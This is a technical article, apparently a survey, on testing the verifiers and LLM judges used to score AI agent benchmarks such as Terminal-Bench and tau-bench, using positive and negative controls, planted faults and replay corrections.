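Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that the biggest gain in overall score was 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code. Across all 89 tasks, the pass rate rose by about 4 points on average, and the two weakest agents scored lower than before. A false reject lowers an agent's score only if the agent has produced a correct solution, and 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard ones that weak agents rarely solve.

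The ranking of the 19 agents hardly changed after the repair. Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.958 (95% confidence interval 0.881 to 0.979). With 19 agents, this means a typical agent moved one or two places, and the largest move was three. Someone choosing between two adjacent agents could easily have picked a different one after the repair, although some of the movement may be ordinary variation between runs.

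Buchanan led the Terminal-Bench 2.1 release, so the maintainers were largely judging their own repairs. Version 4.0 fixed another 19 tasks.

### Verifiers that language models write

Many tasks that developers want to use for training or evaluation lack a verifier, and developers increasingly ask agents to write one. The agent sees the task and its environment but no reference solution, so it has to work out which features of a solution are required and which are optional. It often treats optional features as required.

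Yin and colleagues had 19 models write verifiers for their 222 tasks and tested the verifiers on 4,993 hidden candidates, 1,566 correct and 3,427 wrong. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79% to 96% of the wrong candidates but accepted only 21% to 70% of the correct ones. The gap between the two rates was widest on tasks that change the state of an environment, such as a customer's account, where the verifiers accepted an average of 28% of the correct candidates.

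On those tasks, the verifiers from GPT-5.6-sol accepted none of the candidates designed to trick them, but they rejected 77% of the correct candidates. If Yin and colleagues had tested only with these attacks, they would have found no errors.

In a τ²-Bench banking task, an agent has to submit a card application for a customer and record why the customer wants to close an account. GPT-6-astra, the best of the 19 models, wrote a verifier for this task while running in Claude Code. To catch agents that make unrelated changes, the verifier rejected any run that used a tool outside a list of permitted ones. The list left out a query that looks up the customer's past disputes, even though the query changes nothing and is in the task's public list of tools. All nine correct candidates used the query, so the verifier rejected them all.

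The model had tried to test its verifier on a correct solution of its own, but the test failed because the model had used up its allowance for running the environment. That solution didn't use the missing query either. The model submitted the verifier anyway and acknowledged that it had never seen a correct solution pass.

Some verifiers reject every candidate for their task, right or wrong. In Yin and colleagues' detailed records for nine models, these verifiers produced between 88% and 96% of all false rejects. Testing each one on a single correct solution would have exposed it. For generated verifiers, then, the first priority is to get one trustworthy positive control, and equivalent variants come second.

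A model's own solutions make poor variants for testing its verifier because they share the model's assumptions. For one task in the web framework Django, the model's verifier passed a fix in `query.py` but rejected correct fixes that edited an `__init__.py` file. The model never tried a fix of the second kind, and more tests of fixes in `query.py` wouldn't have revealed the problem. Yin and colleagues chose the cases they examined in detail to explain failures, so these cases don't show how often each cause occurs.

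Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency on Terminal-Bench. They ran the generated verifiers on the reference solutions for 33 tasks, all of which pass the official tests. Verifiers from their own system, Veritas, accepted 45% of the reference solutions, and verifiers from the seven off-the-shelf programs accepted between 30% and 42%. Missing verdicts counted as rejections, but that explains little of the Veritas result, because Veritas left only 7 of 189 candidates without a verdict. Even if all 7 had been reference solutions, it would have accepted only 15 of the remaining 26, or 58%. The same verifiers rejected nearly all no-op runs and 89% of damaged solutions, so negative controls alone would have made them look dependable.

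The two results aren't fully independent, since three names appear on both papers, but they cover different tasks and several different models.

### Strict checks, loose checks and the task text

Loosening a check lets more correct solutions through and often more wrong ones too. Here is how three versions of the refund task's message check treat four messages, assuming that the refund itself is right:

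| Message | Is it correct? | Exact text of the reference | Contains "$80" | Contains the number 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have refunded $80 to your card ending in 4242." | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "I have refunded 80 dollars to your card." | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "I have refunded $800 to your card." | No | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| "I cannot refund the $80." | No | Fail | Pass | Pass |

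The exact comparison never accepts a wrong message, but it rejects nearly every correct one. Reading the amount as a number reduces both kinds of error compared with searching for "$80", because it accepts "80 dollars" and rejects "$800". Improvements like this are worth looking for before accepting a trade-off. The last message still passes, and a rule strict enough to reject it, such as requiring the words "have refunded", would also reject the correct message "Your $80 is on its way."

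Zhang and colleagues give Veritas a set of principles for writing verifiers, one of which is to use the weakest comparison that still separates correct solutions from wrong ones. Without these principles, Veritas wrote more checks and rejected more correct candidates on τ²-Bench. Its agreement with the official verdicts fell from 0.79 to 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

However, a verifier whose comparison is too weak can accept wrong answers. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to find which positions in six protein sequences have an unnamed feature, and only one exact answer is right. A verifier by Qwen Code, another agent program, used its own rule to predict the answer and required an exact match. The rule was wrong, so the verifier rejected the reference. Veritas's verifier checked only the format of the answer and whether each position held a cysteine, the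 amino acid that has the feature. It accepted the reference and rejected all six wrong candidates, but each of those candidates had a missing or damaged answer file. It would have accepted a correctly formatted answer that listed the wrong cysteines. Neither verifier is fit to score this task, and it's hard to see how one could be without access to the answer.

Sometimes it is unclear which solutions are correct. Suppose an agent refunds the kettle in two payments, $50 and $30, both to card 4242. The customer gets the right amount on the right card, but the refunds table has two rows instead of one, so the state check fails. This is a false reject only if the shop allows split refunds, which isn't specified in the task statement. The evaluator can add "in a single payment" to the statement, or change the verifier to add up the refunds on each card.

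People repairing Terminal-Bench tasks repeatedly had to choose between changing the instructions and changing the tests. In 11 tasks where the two didn't match, the company Z.ai edited the instructions to state what the tests check. Buchanan and colleagues later repaired the same 11 tasks but more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. They argue that telling the agent what the verifier expects gives away part of the solution. This is a good reason to change the tests when the extra requirement is arbitrary, like the name `get_annotation`. If the requirement matters to the people who would use the result, it belongs in the instructions, even if stating it makes the task easier.

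"The task text" given to whoever writes a verifier or labels its controls has to include everything the agent can consult, such as a company's policy or the conventions in nearby code. In a τ²-Bench airline task, a customer with silver membership books a basic-economy ticket and wants all her free baggage. The airline's policy, which the agent attempting the task can read, gives her one free bag. Claude Code had to write the verifier without seeing the policy. It looked through the existing reservations, saw that no basic-economy passenger had any bags, and wrote a verifier that required zero, which rejected the correct booking.

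## Planting faults in the verifier

If every control gets the expected verdict, the verifier may be sound, or the controls may be too weak to find its faults. To test the controls, evaluators can deliberately plant a fault in the verifier and run the same controls again. If no verdict changes, the controls would also miss the same fault introduced by accident. This differs from a corruption test, which damages solutions to test the verifier.

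### The simplest faults

The crudest faulty verifiers pass everything, fail everything, or pass only an exact copy of the reference solution. Yin and colleagues require each control suite in VerifierBench to expose all three, and the suites for all 222 tasks do. Negative controls expose the verifier that passes everything, positive controls expose the one that fails everything, and equivalent variants expose the one that passes only an exact copy.

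Zhang and colleagues put each official verifier through a series of tests, called gates, before they trust its verdicts. The second gate requires the verifier to accept at least one candidate and reject at least one other. This rules out a verifier that always gives the same verdict, but not one that accepts only the reference solution. Their suite for SWE-bench Verified consists of the reference patch, an empty patch and the reference patch with one line missing, so a verifier that compared each patch with the reference character by character would judge all three correctly.

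Here are the verdicts of six faulty versions of the refund verifier on six controls. The first two controls are correct and the other four are wrong. Bold marks a verdict that differs from the original verifier's.

| Verifier | Reference | Extra lookup of A102 | No-op | Claim without refund | Refund without message | Refund to card 7731 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
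| Always passes | Pass | Pass | **Pass** | **Pass** | **Pass** | **Pass** |
| Always fails | **Fail** | **Fail** | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Passes only the reference transcript | Pass | **Fail** | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| State check deleted | Pass | Pass | Fail | **Pass** | Fail | **Pass** |
| Message check deleted | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | **Pass** | Fail |
| Refund's destination not compared | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | **Pass** |

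An evaluator who ran only the reference and the no-op would notice the first two faults and miss the other four.

### Deleting one check at a time

Deleting checks is the most systematic way to plant faults, because the evaluator can work through the verifier from top to bottom:

1. Run the control suite on the undamaged verifier and record the verdicts.
2. Copy the verifier and delete one check, or make it succeed whatever the candidate.
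3. Run the same controls through the harness and compare the verdicts.
4. If none has changed, look for a candidate that only the deleted check would reject, and add it to the suite.
5. Restore the check and move on to the next one.

Yin and colleagues planted faults in the verifier for every task in VerifierBench. They wrote the changes by hand, between 2 and 11 per task depending on the source benchmark, for a total of 1,410. Some remove a required check, some replace a condition with one that always holds, and some alter how the verifier handles test results. A change counts as detected only if the original and changed verifiers both return a proper verdict on the same candidate and the verdicts differ. This rule excludes crashes, which are common in damaged programs and would overstate how well a suite detects faults.

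They report that the suites detected every change. But a task had to pass this check to stay in the benchmark, so the perfect score applies only to the finished suites and can't be used to predict how a new one would do. The same team wrote both the changes and the suites.

Zhang and colleagues' third gate similarly requires at least one candidate to expose the deletion when they remove one check from the verifier. They applied this gate to τ²-Bench and SWE-bench Verified but not to the two terminal benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, they report that the suite detected a deleted test on all 140 tasks. With only three patches per task, a result like this depends on which test is deleted. An empty patch fails every test for the reported bug, so deleting one of several such tests won't change the patch's verdict.

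Test suites that nobody has tested in this way can have very large gaps. In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) examined his own verifier, which checks bundles of evidence that support published claims about agents and had 112 statements that could reject a bundle. He deleted these statements one at a time and reran all his tests, which still passed for 75 of the deletions. He had made 16 tampered bundles specifically to show that the verifier could reject things, but these alone detected only 10 of the deletions.

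Hill then tried two remedies. First he fixed four faults he had found by hand and added tests for them, but this barely helped. The tests now detected 39 of 119 deletions (the fixes had added some rejection statements), and still only 37 of the original 112. Then he wrote a test for each remaining rejection statement, and the tests detected 112 of the 119 deletions. Some of that gain is automatic, since a test written to trigger a particular rejection will detect its deletion. This is one author's measurement of one system, but it suggests that each check in an agent verifier should also have a negative control that fails that check and passes all the others.

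### Why a planted fault can go unnoticed

Running the suite on one correct version of a program and one with many faults is quicker, but Xu and Tao (2026) show why it isn't enough in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*. They studied software that keeps the messages on a user's screen correct when updates from an agent arrive late, twice or in the wrong order. They tested it with a suite of 11 checks. The correct version passed all 11, and a version with six kinds of planted fault failed eight.

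Xu and Tao then planted a single fault by removing the rule that ignores an update that has already arrived. The faulty version passed all 11 checks, including two meant to test for duplicate updates. In those two tests, the duplicates carried old sequence numbers, so a separate ordering rule discarded them. The duplicates also contained whole messages, which replace any earlier copy, so they would have left no trace even without a number. Xu and Tao had to write a new test in which the duplicate had no sequence number and added text to an existing message.

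They then tried ten faults specified by an outside reader, of which the suite missed five. For three of these, the test inputs never made the faulty software behave differently. The other two corrupted its internal state, but nothing that the checks could see. The same two problems can occur when the planted faults are in a verifier:

- **The fault is never activated.** Suppose the evaluator makes the refund verifier ignore the customer's store credit. None of the six controls in the table changes the store credit, so the damaged verifier treats them exactly as before. The suite needs a new candidate, such as an agent that issues the right refund and also adds $80 of store credit.
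- **Another check masks the fault.** The no-op can't expose the deletion of the state check, because the missing message still makes it fail.

Yin and colleagues deal with masking by switching off the interfering check in both the original verifier and the damaged one, then comparing the two. For the refund verifier, this would mean deleting the message check from both. The no-op would then fail the version with a state check and pass the version without one. Such a comparison shows that a candidate reaches the check removed as the planted fault, but not that removing that check alone would change any verdict. Yin and colleagues document 87 of these comparisons and accordingly don't count them as ordinary detections. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that the suites detected all 1,410 changes, and the number of ordinary detections could be as low as 1,323.

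A deleted check may also be redundant. If the refund verifier had a third check that counted the rows in the refunds table, deleting it would never change a verdict, because the state check already compares the whole table. Such a deletion is like a harmless corruption, and the evaluator shouldn't count it as a gap in the suite.

### Faults outside the checks

Verifiers also contain code that runs the checks, reads their results and reports the verdict. A fault in this code can change the verdict even if every check is right.

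Yin and colleagues found several such faults while screening the original verifiers of the tasks they had collected. Deleting checks and trying the three crude verifiers are two of the six tests in their screening. The others are:

- **Replay.** They run the verifier on every candidate and compare its verdict with the candidate's label.
- **Repeatability.** Running the verifier again from the same starting state must give the same verdict.
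- **Provenance.** Each recorded verdict must be traceable to the exact candidate and verifier version that produced it.
- **Consistent labels.** Two candidates that give the verifier identical information can't have opposite labels. A correct refusal and a no-op run would break this rule if the verifier saw only the final database.

They dropped 45 of their initial 267 tasks because of faults in the source benchmarks. Of these, 37 came from Terminal-Bench, which lost all its tasks. They dropped 35 of the 37 because the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passed. This fault could occur even with perfect tests, and only a control that caused a test to be skipped would have exposed it. On another task, the verifier opens a web page and fails the candidate if an alert appears. When the browser didn't start, there was no alert, so the candidate passed. On three SWE-bench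 tasks, a report with no test results earned full credit, which let an attempt that did nothing pass.

An evaluator can plant faults like these too. Some of Yin and colleagues' changes for SWE-bench affect how the verifier treats missing tests, expected failures and empty reports. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* gives another reason to test this code. Machine-checked proofs detected all the planted changes to arithmetic in its programs, but only 65% of the changes to return values and none of the handwritten faults in the code that prints the verdict. The evaluator could make the refund harness record "pass" whenever the verifier returns nothing, then check that at least one control reveals the change.

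### How τ-bench's verifier replaced the agent's database

The fault that Chen's audit found in τ-bench lies in what the verifier leaves behind. The reward function works like this:

1. It computes a hash (a short code that identifies the contents) of the database the agent left.
2. It resets the database to its starting contents.
3. It carries out the reference solution in that same database.
4. It computes a second hash and compares it with the first.
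5. It returns the verdict, but never puts the agent's database back.

Suppose an agent working on the refund task refunds $88 instead of $80. When the session ends, the function compares the $88 refund with the expected $80, and the database check correctly fails. The database now contains the reference solution's $80 refund. If the harness calls the function again, the first step hashes this database, so the function compares the reference with itself and the database check passes.

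τ-bench's own runner never makes that second call, but Chen's harness did. He accordingly splits the responsibility: the unsafe side effect is in τ-bench, and the second reading was his own.

The problem shows up with an agent that says goodbye without changing anything on a task that requires a change. When Chen's harness scored this agent with the original function, the database check passed. After he repaired the function to save and restore the database, the check failed.

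### Chen's eight checks

Chen's suite for finding such faults consists of five invariants and three known-answer controls. A verifier should satisfy the invariants on any task, whether or not the candidate is correct. The controls test whether the verdict is right.

| Check | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Invariant 1: no side effects | Calling the verifier leaves the graded database unchanged |
| Invariant 2: repeat scoring | Two calls give the same verdict and leave the same database |
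| Invariant 3: order | The verdict doesn't depend on the order in which the harness scores episodes |
| Invariant 4: errors | If the verifier hits an error partway through, it restores the database and reports the error |
| Invariant 5: end of session | Once the session has ended, the environment still holds the agent's database, with no extra actions added |
| Control 1: known wrong | An agent that does nothing, or only says the right words, fails |
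| Control 2: reference | The reference solution passes |
| Control 3: spelling | A permitted alternative spelling of a required answer passes |

The invariants can't detect a verifier that gives wrong verdicts without changing the database. The controls can miss a verifier that gives the right verdict but damages the database, because the damage affects only whatever reads the database next.

Chen recommends running repeat scoring and the end-of-session check automatically whenever the harness's code changes. Neither needs a model or a person. Repeat scoring has to use a wrong candidate, because τ-bench's faulty function passes a correct one both times. The first of the two verdicts also has to be the one from the end of the session. The database has already changed by the time an outside harness makes its first call, so two later calls would both pass the wrong candidate.

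### Planting 21 faults

To measure how well the eight checks work, Chen planted 21 faults of seven kinds, with several versions of each kind. He tried them on τ-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks, and a small artificial domain he wrote. The retail and airline tasks share scoring code, so the three targets are not fully independent.

A planted fault may make no practical difference on a particular target. Chen therefore compared each damaged verifier with the original on a set of probes. Of the 63 combinations of fault and target, 57 behaved differently from the original, and he used these for the main result:

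| Planted fault | Combinations | Detected | Check that was indispensable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the database and never restores it | 9 | 9 | Known wrong |
| Restores the database only if no error occurs | 9 | 9 | Errors |
| Restores the database but not the list of the agent's actions | 9 | 9 | None |
| Lets earlier episodes affect the verdict | 9 | 9 | Order |
| Always passes | 9 | 6 | Known wrong |
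| Ignores the database | 7 | 7 | Known wrong |
| Compares required text too literally | 5 | 5 | Spelling |
| Total | 57 | 54 | |

The suite detected 54 of the 57 (95%) and raised no false alarm on the repaired verifier. For the other six combinations, the probes didn't show whether the fault made any difference. The suite detected two of these, so at least those two must have behaved differently in a way the probes missed. Including all six, the suite detected 56 of 63 (89%).

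A check is indispensable for a kind of fault if removing it would let some detected version of that fault through. Four of the eight checks weren't indispensable for any kind of fault: no side effects, repeat scoring, end of session and the reference control. They can still be useful. The end-of-session check catches τ-bench's real defect most directly, and when Chen planted that defect in the repaired code, the check raised an alarm on every task he sampled in both domains. Other checks also detect this defect, so the end-of-session check isn't indispensable. The result also depends on which faults he planted. None of the seven kinds is a verifier that always fails, the fault that replaying the reference exposes most easily.

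Chen built all 21 faulty versions himself and says the figures apply only to this set. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) got a very different result in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, where a program generated the faults. Their checker tests whether a benchmark's tools work as documented. In a small artificial domain, it missed 225 of the 229 generated changes that affected the tools' behaviour (98%). Only one of the checker's rules was running, so this figure probably exaggerates its weakness. The result also concerns tools rather than verifiers, but it is a reason not to read Chen's 95% as the chance of catching an unknown fault.

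### The fault that Chen's suite missed

All three misses were the same fault, missed once on each target. The faulty verifier catches errors in its own code and hides them. Chen groups it with the verifiers that always pass, so it presumably reports a pass when its code hits an error.

The check on errors should have caught this fault. It makes the verifier hit an error partway through, then tests whether the database is intact and whether the verifier reported the error. Because the faulty verifier reported no error, the check treated the run as if no error had occurred and recorded "not applicable" instead of a violation.

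The other checks couldn't reveal this fault because they don't cause errors, and a verifier like this can give the right verdict on every ordinary candidate. Yin and colleagues found a real example in Terminal-Bench, where the verifier counted a browser's failure to start as evidence that the page was safe.

An evaluator can close this gap by confirming independently that the error happened. The code that causes the error could write a line to a separate log just before causing it. If the line is there but the verifier reports no error, the check should fail. The result would be "not applicable" only when the line is missing. It also makes sense to count the "not applicable" results in every run and investigate any that appear where the evaluator expected a real test.

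The summary by kind of fault would have hidden this result. The suite caught at least one version of every kind on every target, so Chen could truthfully have reported that it caught seven out of seven kinds.

### Correcting the scores by replay

Chen had 4,320 recorded episodes with unreliable scores. He couldn't run the agents again under the same conditions, because the company serving the models offered neither repeatable outputs nor fixed model versions. But τ-bench's database changes only through tool calls, and he had recorded every call, so he could replay them. He kept the recorded results of the message check, which the fault hadn't affected.

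The replay had a control in the 137 episodes where the agent ran out of steps before the session ended. In those episodes the harness's reading was the first one, so the recorded verdict was already right. The replay gave the same verdict on all 137.

The replay reduced database passes from 4,194 to 2,883 and overall success from 94.3% to 65.5%. 2,829 episodes succeeded both before and after the correction, and 1,244 succeeded only before it. No episode changed from failure to success, as expected, because comparing the reference with itself can turn a failure into a pass but not the reverse. Of the 30 tasks, 29 lost at least one success, and the success rate fell by more than 40 percentage points on nine.

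| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success | Change in points | Recorded rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | −33.6 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | −24.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | −24.0 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | −33.1 | 4 | 4 |

The recorded ranking had little to do with whether the agents made the right changes to the database. Even if all 137 episodes that ran out of steps passed the database check, at least 4,057 of the other 4,183 (97%) must have passed it too. The agents differed mostly in whether they said the required things and finished in time.

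DeepSeek's recorded lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was 0.3 points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 1.4). After the correction, it trails Qwen3.7-Plus by 8.8 points (2.0 to 15.6) and Qwen3.8-Max by 7.6 points (0.5 to 14.7). The recorded scores gave no reason to prefer either Qwen model to DeepSeek, but the corrected scores do, at least for these 30 tasks.

Replay takes much less compute than running the agents again, and it needs no model. It works only if the harness records every action that can change the environment, in a form another program can carry out. For example, if τ-bench's customer could also have changed the database, Chen would have needed a record of those changes too.

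### Why the method failed on AppWorld

Chen also tried his suite on AppWorld, whose developers wrote their scoring code independently of τ-bench. He couldn't complete the audit and reports no detection rate for it.

The suite needs to create a fresh environment for a benchmark task, compute a signature of the state that the verifier grades, call the verifier, and find the code in which to plant faults. To test whether the verifier accepts a correct solution, it also has to produce the final state that the reference solution leaves behind. AppWorld creates that state only while its own software is running an episode. Chen had a log of the reference solution's calls, but his harness couldn't rebuild the state from it. Three of the 21 tasks he had set aside for the test looked usable, but they were false positives caused by the same rebuilding problem.

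Without a working positive control, an alarm from the suite could mean either that AppWorld's verifier was faulty or that Chen's harness had built the wrong state. Benchmark developers could prevent this ambiguity by providing a function that runs the reference solution and returns the resulting environment.

Faults can still be planted in AppWorld in some cases. Yin and colleagues planted 84 in its verifiers, three for each of 28 tasks, by altering how the verifiers compare answers, test the final state and handle failures. Their candidates were programs that solve the task, which AppWorld can run itself. That is probably why they didn't have to rebuild a final state from a log.

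## Controls for model judges

The refund verifier's message check can't distinguish "I have refunded $80" from "I cannot refund the $80". A language model could replace this check. The evaluator would give the model the order, the agent's messages and a rubric question, such as "Did the agent tell the customer the correct amount of the refund?", and use its answer as the verdict. Such a judge would probably classify both messages correctly, but it is harder to test than a line of code.

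A language model may return different verdicts on the same input, which a program almost never does, so one unexpected verdict could be a fault or just chance. Changing a candidate's wording, length or layout can also change the verdict, even when the content stays the same. A model judge also has no source code from which the evaluator could list its checks. The rubric lists what the judge should check, but the model may not apply every question in it, or may apply a standard that nobody wrote down. Deleting a question from the rubric, the closest equivalent to deleting a check from a program, might therefore change nothing. The evaluator can find out what the judge checks only by giving it candidates and recording the verdicts.

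Those verdicts apply only to the judge that produced them. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara et al., 2026) defines a judge as a combination of model, prompt template, rubric, decoding settings, the parser that reads the model's answer, and the software that serves the model, and it counts a change to any of these as a new judge. The parts can fail separately. On one benchmark, *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan et al., 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often returned a score that contradicted its written reasoning, and therefore used Claude Opus 4.5 instead.

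### One pair of tests for the refund message

The basic controls are of two kinds. A flip test changes the candidate in a way that must change the verdict, and an invariance test changes it in a way that must not. For the refund task, both can start from the message in the reference solution:

| Message to the customer | Test | Required verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I have refunded $80 to your card ending in 4242." | None (original) | Pass |
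| "I have refunded $88 to your card ending in 4242." | Flip | Fail |
| "Your $80 refund has gone to the card ending in 4242." | Invariance | Pass |

The second message is a near-miss, which tests whether the verdict flips, and the third is an equivalent variant like the ones for programs, which tests whether the verdict stays the same. Neither test is much use alone, because a judge that passes everything gets a perfect score on invariance tests, and a judge that changes its verdict whenever the text changes gets a perfect score on flip tests. The evaluator also has to confirm that the original passes, since a judge that fails all three messages would satisfy the invariance test despite being wrong about both the original and the variant.

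The evaluator can change the evidence as well as the message. If the order is changed to list the kettle at $88 and the message still reports $80, the verdict should become a fail. If the message is then changed to $88, the verdict should return to a pass. A judge that only considers whether the message sounds complete would pass every version. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes such paired changes. The tool can also add a requirement to the task without changing the answer, which should lower the verdict, or reorder the judge's rubric, which shouldn't affect it.

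### Who checks the changes

In an early example of this method, *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs* (2024), Doddapaneni and colleagues made answers worse in their facts, reasoning, coherence or adherence to the instructions, and found that judges often failed to notice. The models have changed since then, but later work uses the same design and has the same main difficulty, which is making sure that a damaged answer really is worse and that a reworded one is still just as good. In most of this work, a language model writes the changes, and it can get them wrong.

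Dev and colleagues at RAND built a library that generates both flip tests and invariance tests. For a flip test, a model rewrites an answer so that it clearly violates the rubric but stays on the same topic. The invariance tests paraphrase the answer, make it longer or shorter, or change only its blank lines, spaces and indentation. The researchers ran four judges on small samples from four benchmarks. They used 10 items each from FORTRESS and HarmBench (both about harmful answers) and Persuade (student essays), and 16 from AgentHarm (agents that carry out harmful requests).

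For AgentHarm, a model planned a series of edits to an agent's transcript and a second model made them, either to introduce a violation of the rubric or to remove one. The judges then had to notice:

| Judge | Violations introduced: correct verdicts | Violations removed: correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
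| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

Claude Opus 4.5 looks too lenient and Gemini 2.5 Pro too strict, but each stands out by only three transcripts, which could easily be chance. Even a result of 14 out of 16 is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 98%.

These tests were checked more thoroughly than most. Gemini 3 Pro checked whether each generated change had the intended effect, and then a person reviewed it. On the three benchmarks without agents, the reviewer accepted every change unedited. On AgentHarm, the reviewer had to edit 14 of the 16 transcripts with introduced violations. Dev and colleagues mostly blame the safety training of GPT-4o, which generated the AgentHarm changes. Without the reviewer, many of the judges' apparent errors on these transcripts might have been correct verdicts on transcripts that contained no violation. The automated check was also weaker when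 Gemini 3 Pro raised a safety error, because GPT-4o mini then did the check instead, and it had written the changes for the other three benchmarks.

Confirming that a paraphrase keeps the meaning doesn't settle whether the verdict should stay the same. The length test, for example, adds explanation to an answer. That shouldn't change the verdict on a yes-or-no question about harm, but a student essay with more explanation may deserve a higher mark. When Hassell and colleagues tried out their tool, the model planning the tests left out length changes because the rubric gave credit for depth.

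The result also depends on how large a change in score counts as a failure. Persuade uses a scale from 1 to 6, and Dev and colleagues counted only an exact match as correct. By that standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 4 of 10 paraphrased essays. They report an average error of 0.34 points for this judge on Persuade, so most of its mismatches were probably by one point. On HarmBench and Persuade, the judges did worst on average when only the layout changed. Those errors are hard to justify, because no rubric for either benchmark would reward a change in layout.

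KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, took the opposite approach and had nobody check the changes. Fixed rules in code damage a good answer by cutting off its end, shuffling its sentences, altering its numbers, removing names or repeating sentences. The judge sees the original and the damaged copy side by side and has to pick the original, which KC treats as better "by construction". KC tested one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on 10 answers in each of four languages:

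| Language | Picked the original | Same choice after swapping the order |
|---|---|---|
| English | 82% | 63% |
| Hindi | 84% | 67% |
| Arabic | 77% | 64% |
| Swahili | 66% | 48% |

The second column doesn't depend on the labels, because a judge should make the same choice when the two answers swap positions, whichever is better. It is stronger evidence than the first column that this judge is unreliable, especially in Swahili. The first column relies on the assumption that every rule damaged the answer. Shuffling can leave a short answer in its original order, and altering the numbers does nothing to an answer without any. The rule that removes names looks for capitalised or name-like words, so it may miss names in Hindi and Arabic, whose scripts have no capital letters. An evaluator testing a program has to sort out the same kind of harmless corruptions by hand. If they occur more often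 in some languages than in others, the comparison between languages is also inaccurate.

KC also defines nine ways to damage an agent's run but reports no results for them. They include changing an argument, swapping in the wrong tool, adding a call to a nonexistent tool and repeating steps to make the run longer. These would need checking as well, because dropping an intermediate step, for example, can be as harmless as skipping the order lookup in the refund task.

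### Repeating the original first

If a judge changes its verdict on 5% of items when rerun on the same input, an invariance test will show failures even if the rewording has no effect. Hassell and colleagues therefore first run the judge several times on every unmodified item. They use the most common verdict, or the average score, as the baseline, and report how often the repeated verdicts disagree.

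In one audit, the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 250 conversations from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, on a scale from 1 to 10. When it repeated the scoring, its score moved by more than one point in 4.0% of cases. Reordering the rubric without altering its content raised that to 15.9%, so ordinary variation between repeats accounts for only about a quarter of the changes. One conversation's average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0 after the reordering.

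They then tested three judges on scoring MT-Bench conversations, choosing the better of two search agents' answers in Search Arena, and deciding whether a solution to a school mathematics problem in GSM8K is correct. The figures below are for changes that the model Kimi K3 wrote.

| Task | Judge | Changed on identical input | Changed after a harmless edit | Noticed a harmful edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
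| MT-Bench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.2% | 5.7% | 65.4% |
| MT-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.0% | 12.2% | 68.9% |
| MT-Bench | Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% | 2.4% | 53.0% |
| Search Arena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.2% | 10.5% | Not tested |
| Search Arena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.6% | 8.1% | Not tested |
| Search Arena | Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 13.8% | Not tested |
| GSM8K | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.1% | 0.7% | 54.9% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.3% | 0.6% | 67.6% |
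| GSM8K | Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 3.6% | 9.2% |

In Search Arena, Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of the three judges, almost never changed its choice on identical input, but a harmless edit changed its choice 14% of the time. Getting the same verdict from three runs of a judge is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is sound.

A judge with high accuracy can still miss most harmful edits. On GSM8K, Gemma's verdicts agreed with the known answers 91% of the time, but it detected only 9% of the harmful edits. A judge that passes nearly everything would produce this pattern if most of the original solutions were correct. Hassell and colleagues didn't run harmful edits on Search Arena because making one of two answers worse doesn't necessarily make it the worse one.

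The results for harmful edits are the least trustworthy. A separate model checked that each edit had the intended effect, and Hassell and colleagues report no human check. When they had another model, Qwen3.8-Max, write the same kinds of edits for GSM8K, the share of harmful edits that DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected fell from 68% to 49%. The judge was the same, so the edits must have differed, and some may have been too mild to turn a pass into a fail. Results for harmless edits differed by only half a point on average between the two models that wrote them. A judge's published detection rate is hard to interpret without a sample of the edits.

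### Two answers that should tie

Many judges compare two candidates and either pick the better one or declare a tie. One control for these judges is very easy to build: the evaluator gives the judge the same answer twice and counts any verdict other than a tie as an error. For the refund task, answers A and B would both be "I have refunded $80 to your card ending in 4242." Because the answers are identical, nobody has to check that they are equally good.

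Usami and colleagues call a preference between identical answers dark current, after the signal a light sensor produces in complete darkness. In their first experiment, they gave Llama-3.1-8B 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers, 40 pairs of empty answers and 40 pairs that contained only whitespace. The model rated all 40 ordinary pairs as ties but picked a winner in all 80 blank pairs.

The judge invented no preferences on ordinary text, and all 80 of its false preferences came from blank pairs. Pooling the results gives an error rate of 67% (80 of 120 comparisons), which makes the judge look as if it invents differences most of the time. The blank pairs reveal a problem in how the system handles missing answers, which doesn't matter if the harness rejects empty answers before they reach the judge. Each set of blank pairs also repeated one prompt 40 times, so the 80 errors amount to two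 observations. Usami and colleagues recommend reporting results for blank and ordinary inputs separately. The same advice applies to control suites for single answers, where many easy no-op runs can raise a judge's average detection rate and hide its failures on near-misses.

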